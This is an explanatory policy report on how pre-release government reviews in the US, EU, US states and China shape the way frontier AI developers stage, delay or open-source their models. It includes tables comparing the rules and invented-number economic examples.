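# How review before release changes the way AI developers release their models

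## What is a pre-release review, and in what ways can a model be released?

An AI developer can release a model to selected customers or publish it for anyone to download. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave only around 20 companies access to its new model GPT-5.6, at the request of the US government, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 15 October Meta, the owner of Facebook, put a large model on public download sites, where anyone could copy, run and alter it, as it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Meta could no longer withdraw its model from everyone who had it.

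A pre-release review is a check of a model by a government or an outside body before the developer makes it generally available, meaning that any ordinary customer can use it. The review may be compulsory or done at a government's request. Most reviews concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Whether reviews change how developers release these models depends first on what "release" means, because the word covers some very different acts.

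### Weights, servers and fine-tuning

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A computer with the weights can turn a user's input into an answer. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

Many developers do not release the file of weights. Users of such a closed model send text to servers run by the developer or a partner and get an answer back. Individuals do this through a chat window, while companies usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can charge for each request. For example, OpenAI priced the strongest version of GPT-5.6 at $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and $30 per million sent back, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

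An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. People often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task such as legal drafting. A developer can offer fine-tuning through its servers and keep the altered model there. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model in private, and can train away its refusals to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the training data is harmless and commonly used, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

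People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. That barrier is now lower, since Meta runs its October model on two desktop computers and hosting companies rent it out to people without suitable hardware.

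### The steps of a release

The practice of ranking releases from closed to open owes much to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The paper sorts systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can study it, but the harder it is for the developer to control its risks.

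Her account is now out of date. Its examples are models like GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion, and it has no level for government testers. It also treats staged release as a separate level, although a staged release moves a model through several levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a newer list of seven levels, which leaves out staged release, adds fine-tuning through a server, and counts every level without downloadable weights as closed.

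"Staged release" has changed meaning. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February to 1.5 billion in November. The online post *Staged release* points out that, with closed models, the phrase came to cover almost any limited first release, whether of a weaker version, to a small number of users or as a service without fine-tuning. In 2026 the stages differ mostly in who has access. Dividing Solaiman's middle levels by who has access, while keeping her direction, gives six steps that a frontier model can pass through.

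| Step | What the developer earns | What it learns | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | No sales, though the model may speed up the company's own work | How the model behaves with staff who know it | Nearly everything |
| Government testers | No sales | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that its own tests missed | Nearly everything: it can repair, postpone or cancel |
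| Trusted partners (a limited preview) | Fees from a few customers at most | Whether safeguards stop misuse, and whether they block honest work | Access for each named partner |
| Paying customers, such as business clients or one class of subscriber | Growing fees | What people will pay for, and how strangers misuse it | Access, at the price of angry customers |
| Everyone (general availability) | Fees from the whole market | Rare failures that only appear with very many users | Access, and it can repair the model for all users at once |
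| Published weights | No automatic fee when others run their own copies | What outsiders choose to report | Only its future versions |

Few models take every step. Many closed models never reach the last one, and a developer can publish weights on the first day.

The post *Staged release* distinguishes "deployment", which includes use within the lab, from "release", which requires outside users. A developer that must finish a review before release can therefore let its own staff use the model for months before the review begins.

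In the United States, government testers work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI unreleased models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

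A limited preview can show the developer how safeguards affect ordinary use, which testers whose job is to attack the model are poorly placed to judge. OpenAI wanted its GPT-5.6 preview to show, among other things, whether legitimate users could still get normal work done with the new safeguards in place.

The last column of the table holds only while the weights stay secret. Solaiman reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion through a server before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Once copies circulate, a download site can remove its own, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find another. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. Reviewers therefore have to settle their doubts about a model before its weights are published, whereas they can allow the release of a closed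 model and watch how it is used.

### Four strengths of review

Notification requires the least of a developer. The company tells an authority that it will release a model, and may also describe what the model can do, then releases it on the planned date.

Giving testers access goes further, because officials or outside experts try the model themselves. How much they find depends on the access they get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) describes three levels, from questions and answers with minimal information to a full view of the model's internals. It also notes that outside testers often get limited access and little time. Testing need not delay a launch if it runs alongside the developer's own checks.

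Under a waiting period, the developer must wait a fixed time after handing over the model for review before releasing it. The developer loses sales during that time but knows when it will end. Under an approval requirement, the developer cannot release the model until the authority agrees, however long that takes, and loses more sales if the authority is slow or undecided.

The American framework of 2026 has elements of the three milder forms. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on how capable the model is at cyberattack and defence. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted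 partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days therefore fall before the limited preview, and general availability may come much later.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

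A review can also become stricter without changing its name. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that warns against government vetting of models, gives the example of China's algorithm registry. It began as a light requirement to register after launch, and became a form of licensing when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology.

### Why a voluntary review can bind

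The June order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. A developer may still find the review hard to refuse, partly because the government is a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can use its purchasing to compel what the order leaves voluntary. An agency can make participation a pass-or-fail condition of a contract, or it can score participants higher. Tillipman thinks the softer method is often more powerful at first, since it changes behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. A contractor that builds a model into a product for an agency can also pass the agency's terms on to a developer that has never signed a federal contract.

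Tillipman takes her precedents from neighbouring fields. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services, began as guidance, became in practice a condition of sale and was later written into statute. Her argument is a forecast, because the frontier-model framework had no terms yet when she wrote in June 2026, though the leading American developers were already federal suppliers and wanted more federal business.

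Fear of export controls is a more immediate reason. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and the letter to Anthropic showed developers that the threat was real. The order's disclaimer gives them little protection, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that officials set the threshold for a covered model through a classified process, which gives them some room to widen the review without public notice. In OpenAI's case, the government was to approve preview access customer by customer, according to a memo by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that The Decoder describes.

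The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. An article in the law journal Just Security makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a voluntary regime cannot bind an unwilling developer. I think the two complaints are mostly about different companies.

A developer with federal contracts and customers abroad has a lot to lose by refusing to follow a voluntary rule, while one based overseas with no US government business has much less. The word "voluntary" is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a rule puts on a given company.

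### What would the developer have done anyway?

The effect of a review is the difference between the actual release and the one the developer would have made without it. If a developer submits a model for review and then opens it to only twenty customers at first, the review may have caused that limit, or the developer may have planned it all along. If a company would have run a two-week preview without a review but runs a five-week preview with one, the review added three weeks.

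We cannot observe how a developer would have released a model without review, and quite often that release would have been staged too. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, long before the present framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, two months before the June order, Meta offered select partners API access to its closed model Muse Spark as a "private preview". OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 said both that the government had asked for a limited preview and that the company itself wanted a phased release, because its tests could not capture every way people might misuse a much more capable model. OpenAI also objected to this kind of government access process as a long-term default. That objection suggests the request narrowed the launch beyond what OpenAI would have chosen, although a company that dislikes a review has a reason to give that impression.

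Differences in capability also make it harder to compare reviewed models with unreviewed ones. The government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A jump in capability would also make a careful developer limit a release without being asked, so a simple comparison will attribute some of that caution to the review. The comparison can also understate the review's effect, because a developer that expects a request may plan its preview to meet it, even if no official ever intervenes.

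Four responses to review are plausible enough to test, and each has an innocent explanation:

- The developer starts with a limited preview. It might do so to satisfy officials, or to try out its safeguards and ration scarce computing power.
- The developer publishes the weights. This could be a way around review if the rules exempt open models, and governments have considered such exemptions as well as stricter testing for open models. It could equally be a bid for users.
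- The developer keeps a model below a threshold, for instance a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which a rule applies. Smaller models are also cheaper to train and run.
- The developer launches later in some countries, or leaves them out. Strict rules on AI may be the cause, but so may privacy law, translation or a shortage of servers.

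## Which rules call for review before release, and which models do they cover?

Of the main rules that apply to frontier models in December 2026, only China's make developers wait for a regulator's agreement before offering a model to the public. The US government asks for early access to some models, but developers may refuse. The European Union requires developers to notify officials of very large models and to run their own tests on them. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety documents.

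The rules also differ in what brings a model under them. Under the American order, coverage depends on a model's hacking ability; under the EU and state laws, mainly on the computing power used to train it; and under the Chinese rules, on whether the public can use it. A model can fall under all of these rules or none of them.

### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June covers any model whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold that officials measure with a classified benchmark. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other security officials and then decides which models qualify.

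Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, which the order allows it to do while the model is still in development. It could work this out itself if the order used a compute threshold, a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

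The order's definition is also narrow. It would not include a model that was dangerous only in biology, although Davis Wright Tremaine points out that CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers cover biological and chemical weapons.

The order places the government's 30 days of access before release "to other trusted partners", which is earlier than public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first of those partners. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, also places the 30 days before partner access. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, do the same in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, where they expect the tests to be followed by a narrower release to partners "rather than immediate broad public release". Press accounts, such as Forlini's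 *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

On this reading, the order makes staged release part of the review. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses its full 30 days, trusted partners could have the model at the start of October, but the order sets no deadline for release to everyone else.

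The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start. A model that finds security holes in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so under the order, such a model should reach operators of critical infrastructure early, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions early access for partners but not the 30 days. Anthropic had already used a similar sequence in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of infrastructure companies the first access to its Mythos model.

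The order does not require a partner stage. Developers "would be able to" choose partners together with the government, but nothing in the text forbids moving directly from government testing to general availability.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days for review, much longer than the final version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump declined to sign that draft less than two weeks before the final order because he worried about stifling innovation. The firm found no other substantive difference between the two.

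A developer that stays out faces no penalty under the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Besides the risk to its government contracts, it could have a harder time getting federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as a trusted partner for other models, Levi and colleagues warn. A developer that takes part gets little legal protection, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If testing ran past 30 days, the developer could withdraw or complain but could not sue under the order.

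### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to design by 1 August. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and officials presented it to companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that attended.

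The public has never seen the framework. Axios reported in September that the companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document and now rely largely on memory. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In its reply, the government listed a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July but withheld all of it, along with 29 other records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The details below about its contents come from journalists' unnamed sources.

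Those sources agree that the framework covers leading closed models and exempts open-weight ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it applies to closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who described the same exemption for open models.

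The accounts differ in some details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the framework's contents, gives the test as state-of-the-art capability plus "national security risks", which could include more than hacking, and adds that the framework clearly defines neither term. One person summed up the definition for Axios (2026), in a September *Scoop*, as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be covered, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not be. They also thought a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model was state of the art.

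The framework exempts open models, but the June order does not, because it defines covered models by capability alone. Under the framework, a model that can break into computer networks is covered if the developer keeps it on its own servers but exempt if the developer publishes the weights. This is odd on security grounds, since a developer cannot take back published weights.

The likely defence is that open models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, did not yet match the top American products. Competition may be another motive. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says officials appeared to worry less about Chinese rivals than about a few closed-model companies dominating the market. The article also explains that a voluntary American scheme was never likely to reach Chinese developers, because they have little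 reason to seek the US government's favour and officials were considering other tools against them, such as trade restrictions.

It is unclear how the exemption for open models applies to a model that a company first sells through its servers and intends to publish later. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released", but that covers them only after publication. Before then, any exemption depends on the framework's definition of a covered model as closed-source.

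The review affects how developers handle covered models before release, as well as when they release them. The August *Scoop* reports that during the 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. A developer that normally uses a new model for its own research would lose some of that use. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Officials learn more about what customers will get by testing a near-final model, but the review then comes late in the schedule, when a delay costs the most sales.

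In September, Axios' sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would have access to its model. The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release. Companies that missed the August briefing knew even less, and Semafor reported that people in the industry worried these companies would stay out because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

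### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none of them gives an official the power to approve or refuse a release. All three require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits. The laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

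California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It counts the operations used in original training and later fine-tuning together, so a model can pass the law's computing threshold after its first version is finished. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new one, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any.

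A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy a model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own published framework. The law can therefore affect releases indirectly. If a company's framework promises a certain test before every launch, skipping that test is a violation, even though the state never required it. A developer can avoid this liability by committing to fewer tests in its framework.

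The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, but not giving it to someone mainly for evaluation. In a staged release, a limited preview for paying customers therefore triggers the report, but giving the model to government testers does not. Publishing weights also counts as deployment, and the law has no exemption for open models.

New York came closer to regulating release itself. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3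 million for later ones. New York has begun registering large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but it does not approve each model.

Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Because they are annual and not tied to a company's launches, they need not delay the release of any particular model.

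### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but outside California's definition of a frontier model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

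The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so notification can come months before release. The developer does not have to wait for an answer.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer does this work itself. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds detail, and most leading Western developers signed it. Signatories write a safety report before they put a model on the EU market, and send the report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by launch day. They also agree to use independent evaluators in many cases. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

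Article 53 partly exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence. They don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The American framework, by contrast, exempts open models however capable they are.

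These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that comes to €300 million, far more than a single violation could cost in California.

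The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can launch in Europe without permission but may have to withdraw the model later, so a cautious company has some reason to settle doubts with the AI Office first. A recall has much less effect once people have downloaded the model's weights.

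Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues consider this arrangement more institutionalised than the American one.

### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. The need for review does not depend on compute, so a small public chatbot can need a review while a very large model used only inside a company does not.

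Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The text alone does not clearly require approval. Under the older filing rules it refers to, a provider has ten working days after launch to file. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, expects providers to file before launch. Its provincial and national offices then examine the model before adding it to a public list, with no fixed limit on how long this takes. A company that builds a public service on another company's filed model can usually complete a lighter registration with the regulator's local office.

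The examination mostly covers the content of a model's answers. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as threats to state power, discrimination and infringement of privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. The same model could therefore pass a Chinese filing and fail an American review of hacking ability, or the reverse.

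If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. The measures do not mention open weights. Because the duties apply to those who offer a service, a developer that only publishes weights may not be covered, but anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China is covered.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed separate export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreign customers could still use the model through a website, an app or an API without triggering the controls.

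The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. A new open model might still need a licence before its first release because it would not yet be public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

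### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Main duties | Penalties | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | None; developers may offer access and help choose partners | None | No separate treatment |
| US framework, August 2026 (known from reporting) | Closed model with state-of-the-art capability, at least in hacking | The same 30 days, with a near-final model | For those who take part: secure storage, access logs, limits on staff use | None reported | Exempt |
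| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Report before or at deployment | Published framework and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two lines | No wait for approval | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Covered |
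| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same two lines | Yearly audits from 2028, not tied to launches | Disclosure and independent audits | Enforced by the state | No approval needed to publish |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold or foreseeing it | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal, since August 2026 | Partial relief, which ends at systemic risk |
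| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Public service that could influence opinion | Filing before launch, in practice | Security assessment and content tests | Warnings, suspension, blocking | Covered when someone offers a public service |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Export of a listed AI technology | Licence before export; advance registration for now | Apply for permission | Draft not yet in force | Exempt if already public; otherwise simpler licensing |

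## Why would a review change how a company releases a model?

A review changes how a company releases a model if it makes one kind of release less profitable than another. A frontier model earns the most before a better one draws its customers away, so a developer that waits for officials to review its model loses sales it may never get back. The developer can reduce that loss by selling to a few customers during the review, building a smaller model that the rule does not cover, or publishing the weights if the rule exempts open models.

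### The cost of waiting

Suppose a new model would earn its developer v dollars a week for L weeks, until a rival's better model replaces it. With no review, the developer earns vL dollars.

A review delays the launch by T weeks beyond the developer's own testing and costs F, mainly for staff, lawyers and secure storage. The delay shortens the model's selling life because the rival's model arrives on the same date either way. If the model would earn v per week for L weeks without a review, a developer that sells nothing until the review ends earns v(L − T) − F.

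If the developer can run a limited preview during the review, it earns a share s of its normal income in those weeks, which adds svT. It can instead build a smaller model that falls below the rule's threshold. The smaller model needs no review and sells from the first week, but it brings in only a share k of the normal income, or kvL in total.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model would earn $20 million a week for 26 weeks. The review takes four weeks and costs $5 million. A preview brings in 15% of normal income, and a smaller model brings in 85%.

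| Choice | Formula | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no review in force | vL | $520 million |
| Staged release, with a preview during the review | v(L − T) − F + svT | $447 million |
| Smaller model below the threshold | kvL | $442 million |
| Wait, then release to everyone | v(L − T) − F | $435 million |

The review costs the developer at least $73 million, of which $5 million is direct expense and the rest is lost sales. This developer therefore has far more reason to care about how long a review takes than about how much paperwork it involves.

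With a four-week review, a staged release earns $5 million more than the smaller model. Each further week costs a developer with a preview $17 million but doesn't affect the smaller model's earnings, so the smaller model earns more once the review takes longer than about 4.3 weeks. At 13 weeks, roughly the 90 days in an earlier draft of the American order, a staged release would earn $294 million and the smaller model $442 million.

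A preview recovers income only if it overlaps with the review. The June order, as posted on the White House website, gives the government its 30 days before trusted partners get the model, so a developer that followed it exactly would earn nothing from the model during the review. After a four-week review, the developer would earn $435 million if it released the model to everyone at once, and $367 million if it ran a four-week preview first, so it would add the preview only to satisfy officials or to learn something from it.

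Real values for v and L are hard to estimate. The developer's older models keep selling during a review, and some customers will buy the new one later, so v should include only the income that the developer would lose because of a delay. As for L, the research group Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines many measures of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. The lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in mid-2026.

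If a model earned nothing after losing first place, L would be about seven weeks. A four-week review would then reduce a staged release's income from $140 million to $67 million. Customers do not all leave on the day a rival takes the lead, so the true L is longer. But a fixed delay takes a larger share of income when models replace one another faster.

### Lines that are costly to cross

A rule that applies in full above a line and not at all below it creates a notch, where a small step across the line brings a sudden jump in burden. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) uses the term for taxes where a slight change in behaviour abruptly changes the amount owed. The classic example, from Blinder and Rosen's *Notches*, is public housing, where a household whose income rises just past the limit loses the whole benefit at once. Blinder and Rosen think such schemes deserve their bad reputation in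 welfare policy, but they argue that governments should at least consider them elsewhere.

In the example, the review costs the developer 14% of the model's income. A developer planning a model above the line would earn more by shrinking it if the smaller version kept more than 86% of the income, and by accepting the review otherwise. If many developers made this calculation, models would cluster just below the line, which economists call bunching, and there would be a gap just above it.

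The compute thresholds in force in Europe and California give developers much less reason to shrink their models, because they impose duties but no waiting period. With T at zero, the developer in the example loses only the $5 million in direct costs, so it would shrink its model only if the smaller version kept more than 99% of the income. A version that kept 85% would be worthwhile only if compliance cost more than $78 million.

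The American order involves a waiting period, but its threshold is classified, so developers can't aim just below it. Developers would have the strongest reason to build smaller models if a rule combined a public threshold with a waiting period, but no current Western rule does.

The formula for the smaller model leaves out its lower training cost, which makes it more attractive, and the risk that rivals may replace it sooner because it starts out behind. If it lasted 22 weeks instead of 26, it would earn $374 million, much less than a staged release would.

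A developer chooses a model's size before training it, perhaps long before any official sees it, but can wait until the last few weeks before release to decide whether to offer a preview or publish the weights. A rule announced in June can therefore affect how a company releases its July model, but probably not how large that model is.

### An exemption for open models

In another example with invented numbers, a weaker developer would earn $8 million a week from its closed model. If it published the weights, it would lose those sales but gain $7 million a week through its other products. Open weights can bring in money in several ways. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers for hosting and running them (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*).

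Without a review, the weaker developer keeps its model closed, because it earns $208 million over 26 weeks that way and would earn $182 million by publishing the weights. If only closed models must go through a four-week review, its income from a closed model falls to about $176 million, even with a preview. It would earn about $177 million from a smaller closed model, so it now does best by publishing the weights.

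The leading developer from the first example would not switch to open weights. If it too could gain $7 million a week from them, it would make $182 million by switching and $447 million by staying closed. It would switch only if open weights brought in more than about $17 million a week, nearly as much as its closed sales.

An exemption for open models therefore changes the decisions of firms that were already close to indifferent between open and closed release, but not those of the leading firms. Even a very large company could be close to indifferent if it makes most of its money from something other than selling access to models.

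Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar result with a more general method. In their game, a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets a penalty for developers that fall short. The developer chooses how open to be. A second company then fine-tunes the model, and the two share the revenue. The developer is indifferent between keeping the model closed and meeting the standard when

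p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here p is the penalty, θ is the openness the regulator requires, and δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model. The developer's gain in reputation from an open model, also as a share of revenue, is ε. The model's performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ after, and c is the cost of running the model. If the penalty is smaller than the right-hand side, the developer keeps the model closed.

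If a model performs twice as well both before and after fine-tuning, and nothing else changes, the penalty needed to get its developer to open it also doubles. Developers of strong models therefore tend to pay the penalty and keep their models closed, while developers of weaker models tend to open theirs. Where the penalty and the standard are both very high, some developers leave the market.

Qiu and colleagues use a fixed penalty, which a rich developer hardly notices, whereas a review's delay costs more to a developer that earns more. The four-week review costs the leader $73 million and the weaker firm about $32 million. The leader still stays closed because its closed model earns so much more than an open one would. The game in Qiu and colleagues' paper also has only one developer, so it leaves out the effect of competition.

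A developer can also change how open it is for reasons unrelated to regulation. Xu and colleagues study a developer that supplies a model to another company, which gets better at adapting the model with use. When this experience matters little, the developer does best by being fully open and charging a high fee until the customer leaves. When it matters more, the developer holds information back, because openness would also make a rival's model easier to adopt. When it matters a great deal, the customer is reluctant to leave anyway, so the developer lowers its fee and partly opens up again. A move toward open weights after a new rule may therefore reflect a change in the market.

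### When nobody knows how long the review will take

The developer in the examples knows in advance how long the review will last, but under an approval requirement it has to guess. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as a stopping problem, in which the review has no fixed length because the regulator learns about a product over time and must decide when it knows enough, under political pressure that rises and falls.

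If a review is equally likely to take two weeks or six, the leading developer's expected income is the same as if it always took four, because each week of delay costs the same. A small chance of a very long review is more harmful. If nine reviews in ten take four weeks and the tenth takes 13, the average rises only to 4.9 weeks, but the expected income from a staged release falls to about $432 million, and the smaller model becomes the better choice. A deadline like those drug regulators work to would reduce this risk.

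The prospect of a review can also change what a company does before it submits anything. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can pay for up to two experiments, whose results are public, and can submit the product or withdraw it at any stage. The regulator wants a higher standard than the firm does and can reject any submission.

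Carpenter and Ting show that firms with good private information and an early success tend to submit first, while the others test further or give up. The regulator deters firms from submitting the worst products, but cannot reliably tell products just below its standard from those just above. If the regulator starts out pessimistic, even a firm with an acceptable product may run another experiment before submitting. Some of the delay a review causes therefore comes before submission, so measuring only from the submission date understates the delay.

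In the game, when testing before submission is short, the regulator is more likely to wrongly approve products from firms that can experiment cheaply, which are usually large, but when testing is long, wrongly approved products come more often from smaller firms. Carpenter and Ting tested this on approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that, under certain conditions, mistakes did become rarer as firms got larger.

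The game fits China's filing system better than the American framework, because American officials have no formal veto and a developer can decline to submit. Experiments in the game are also public, whereas an AI developer can keep many of its test results private, so a regulator would learn less from the developer's decision to submit.

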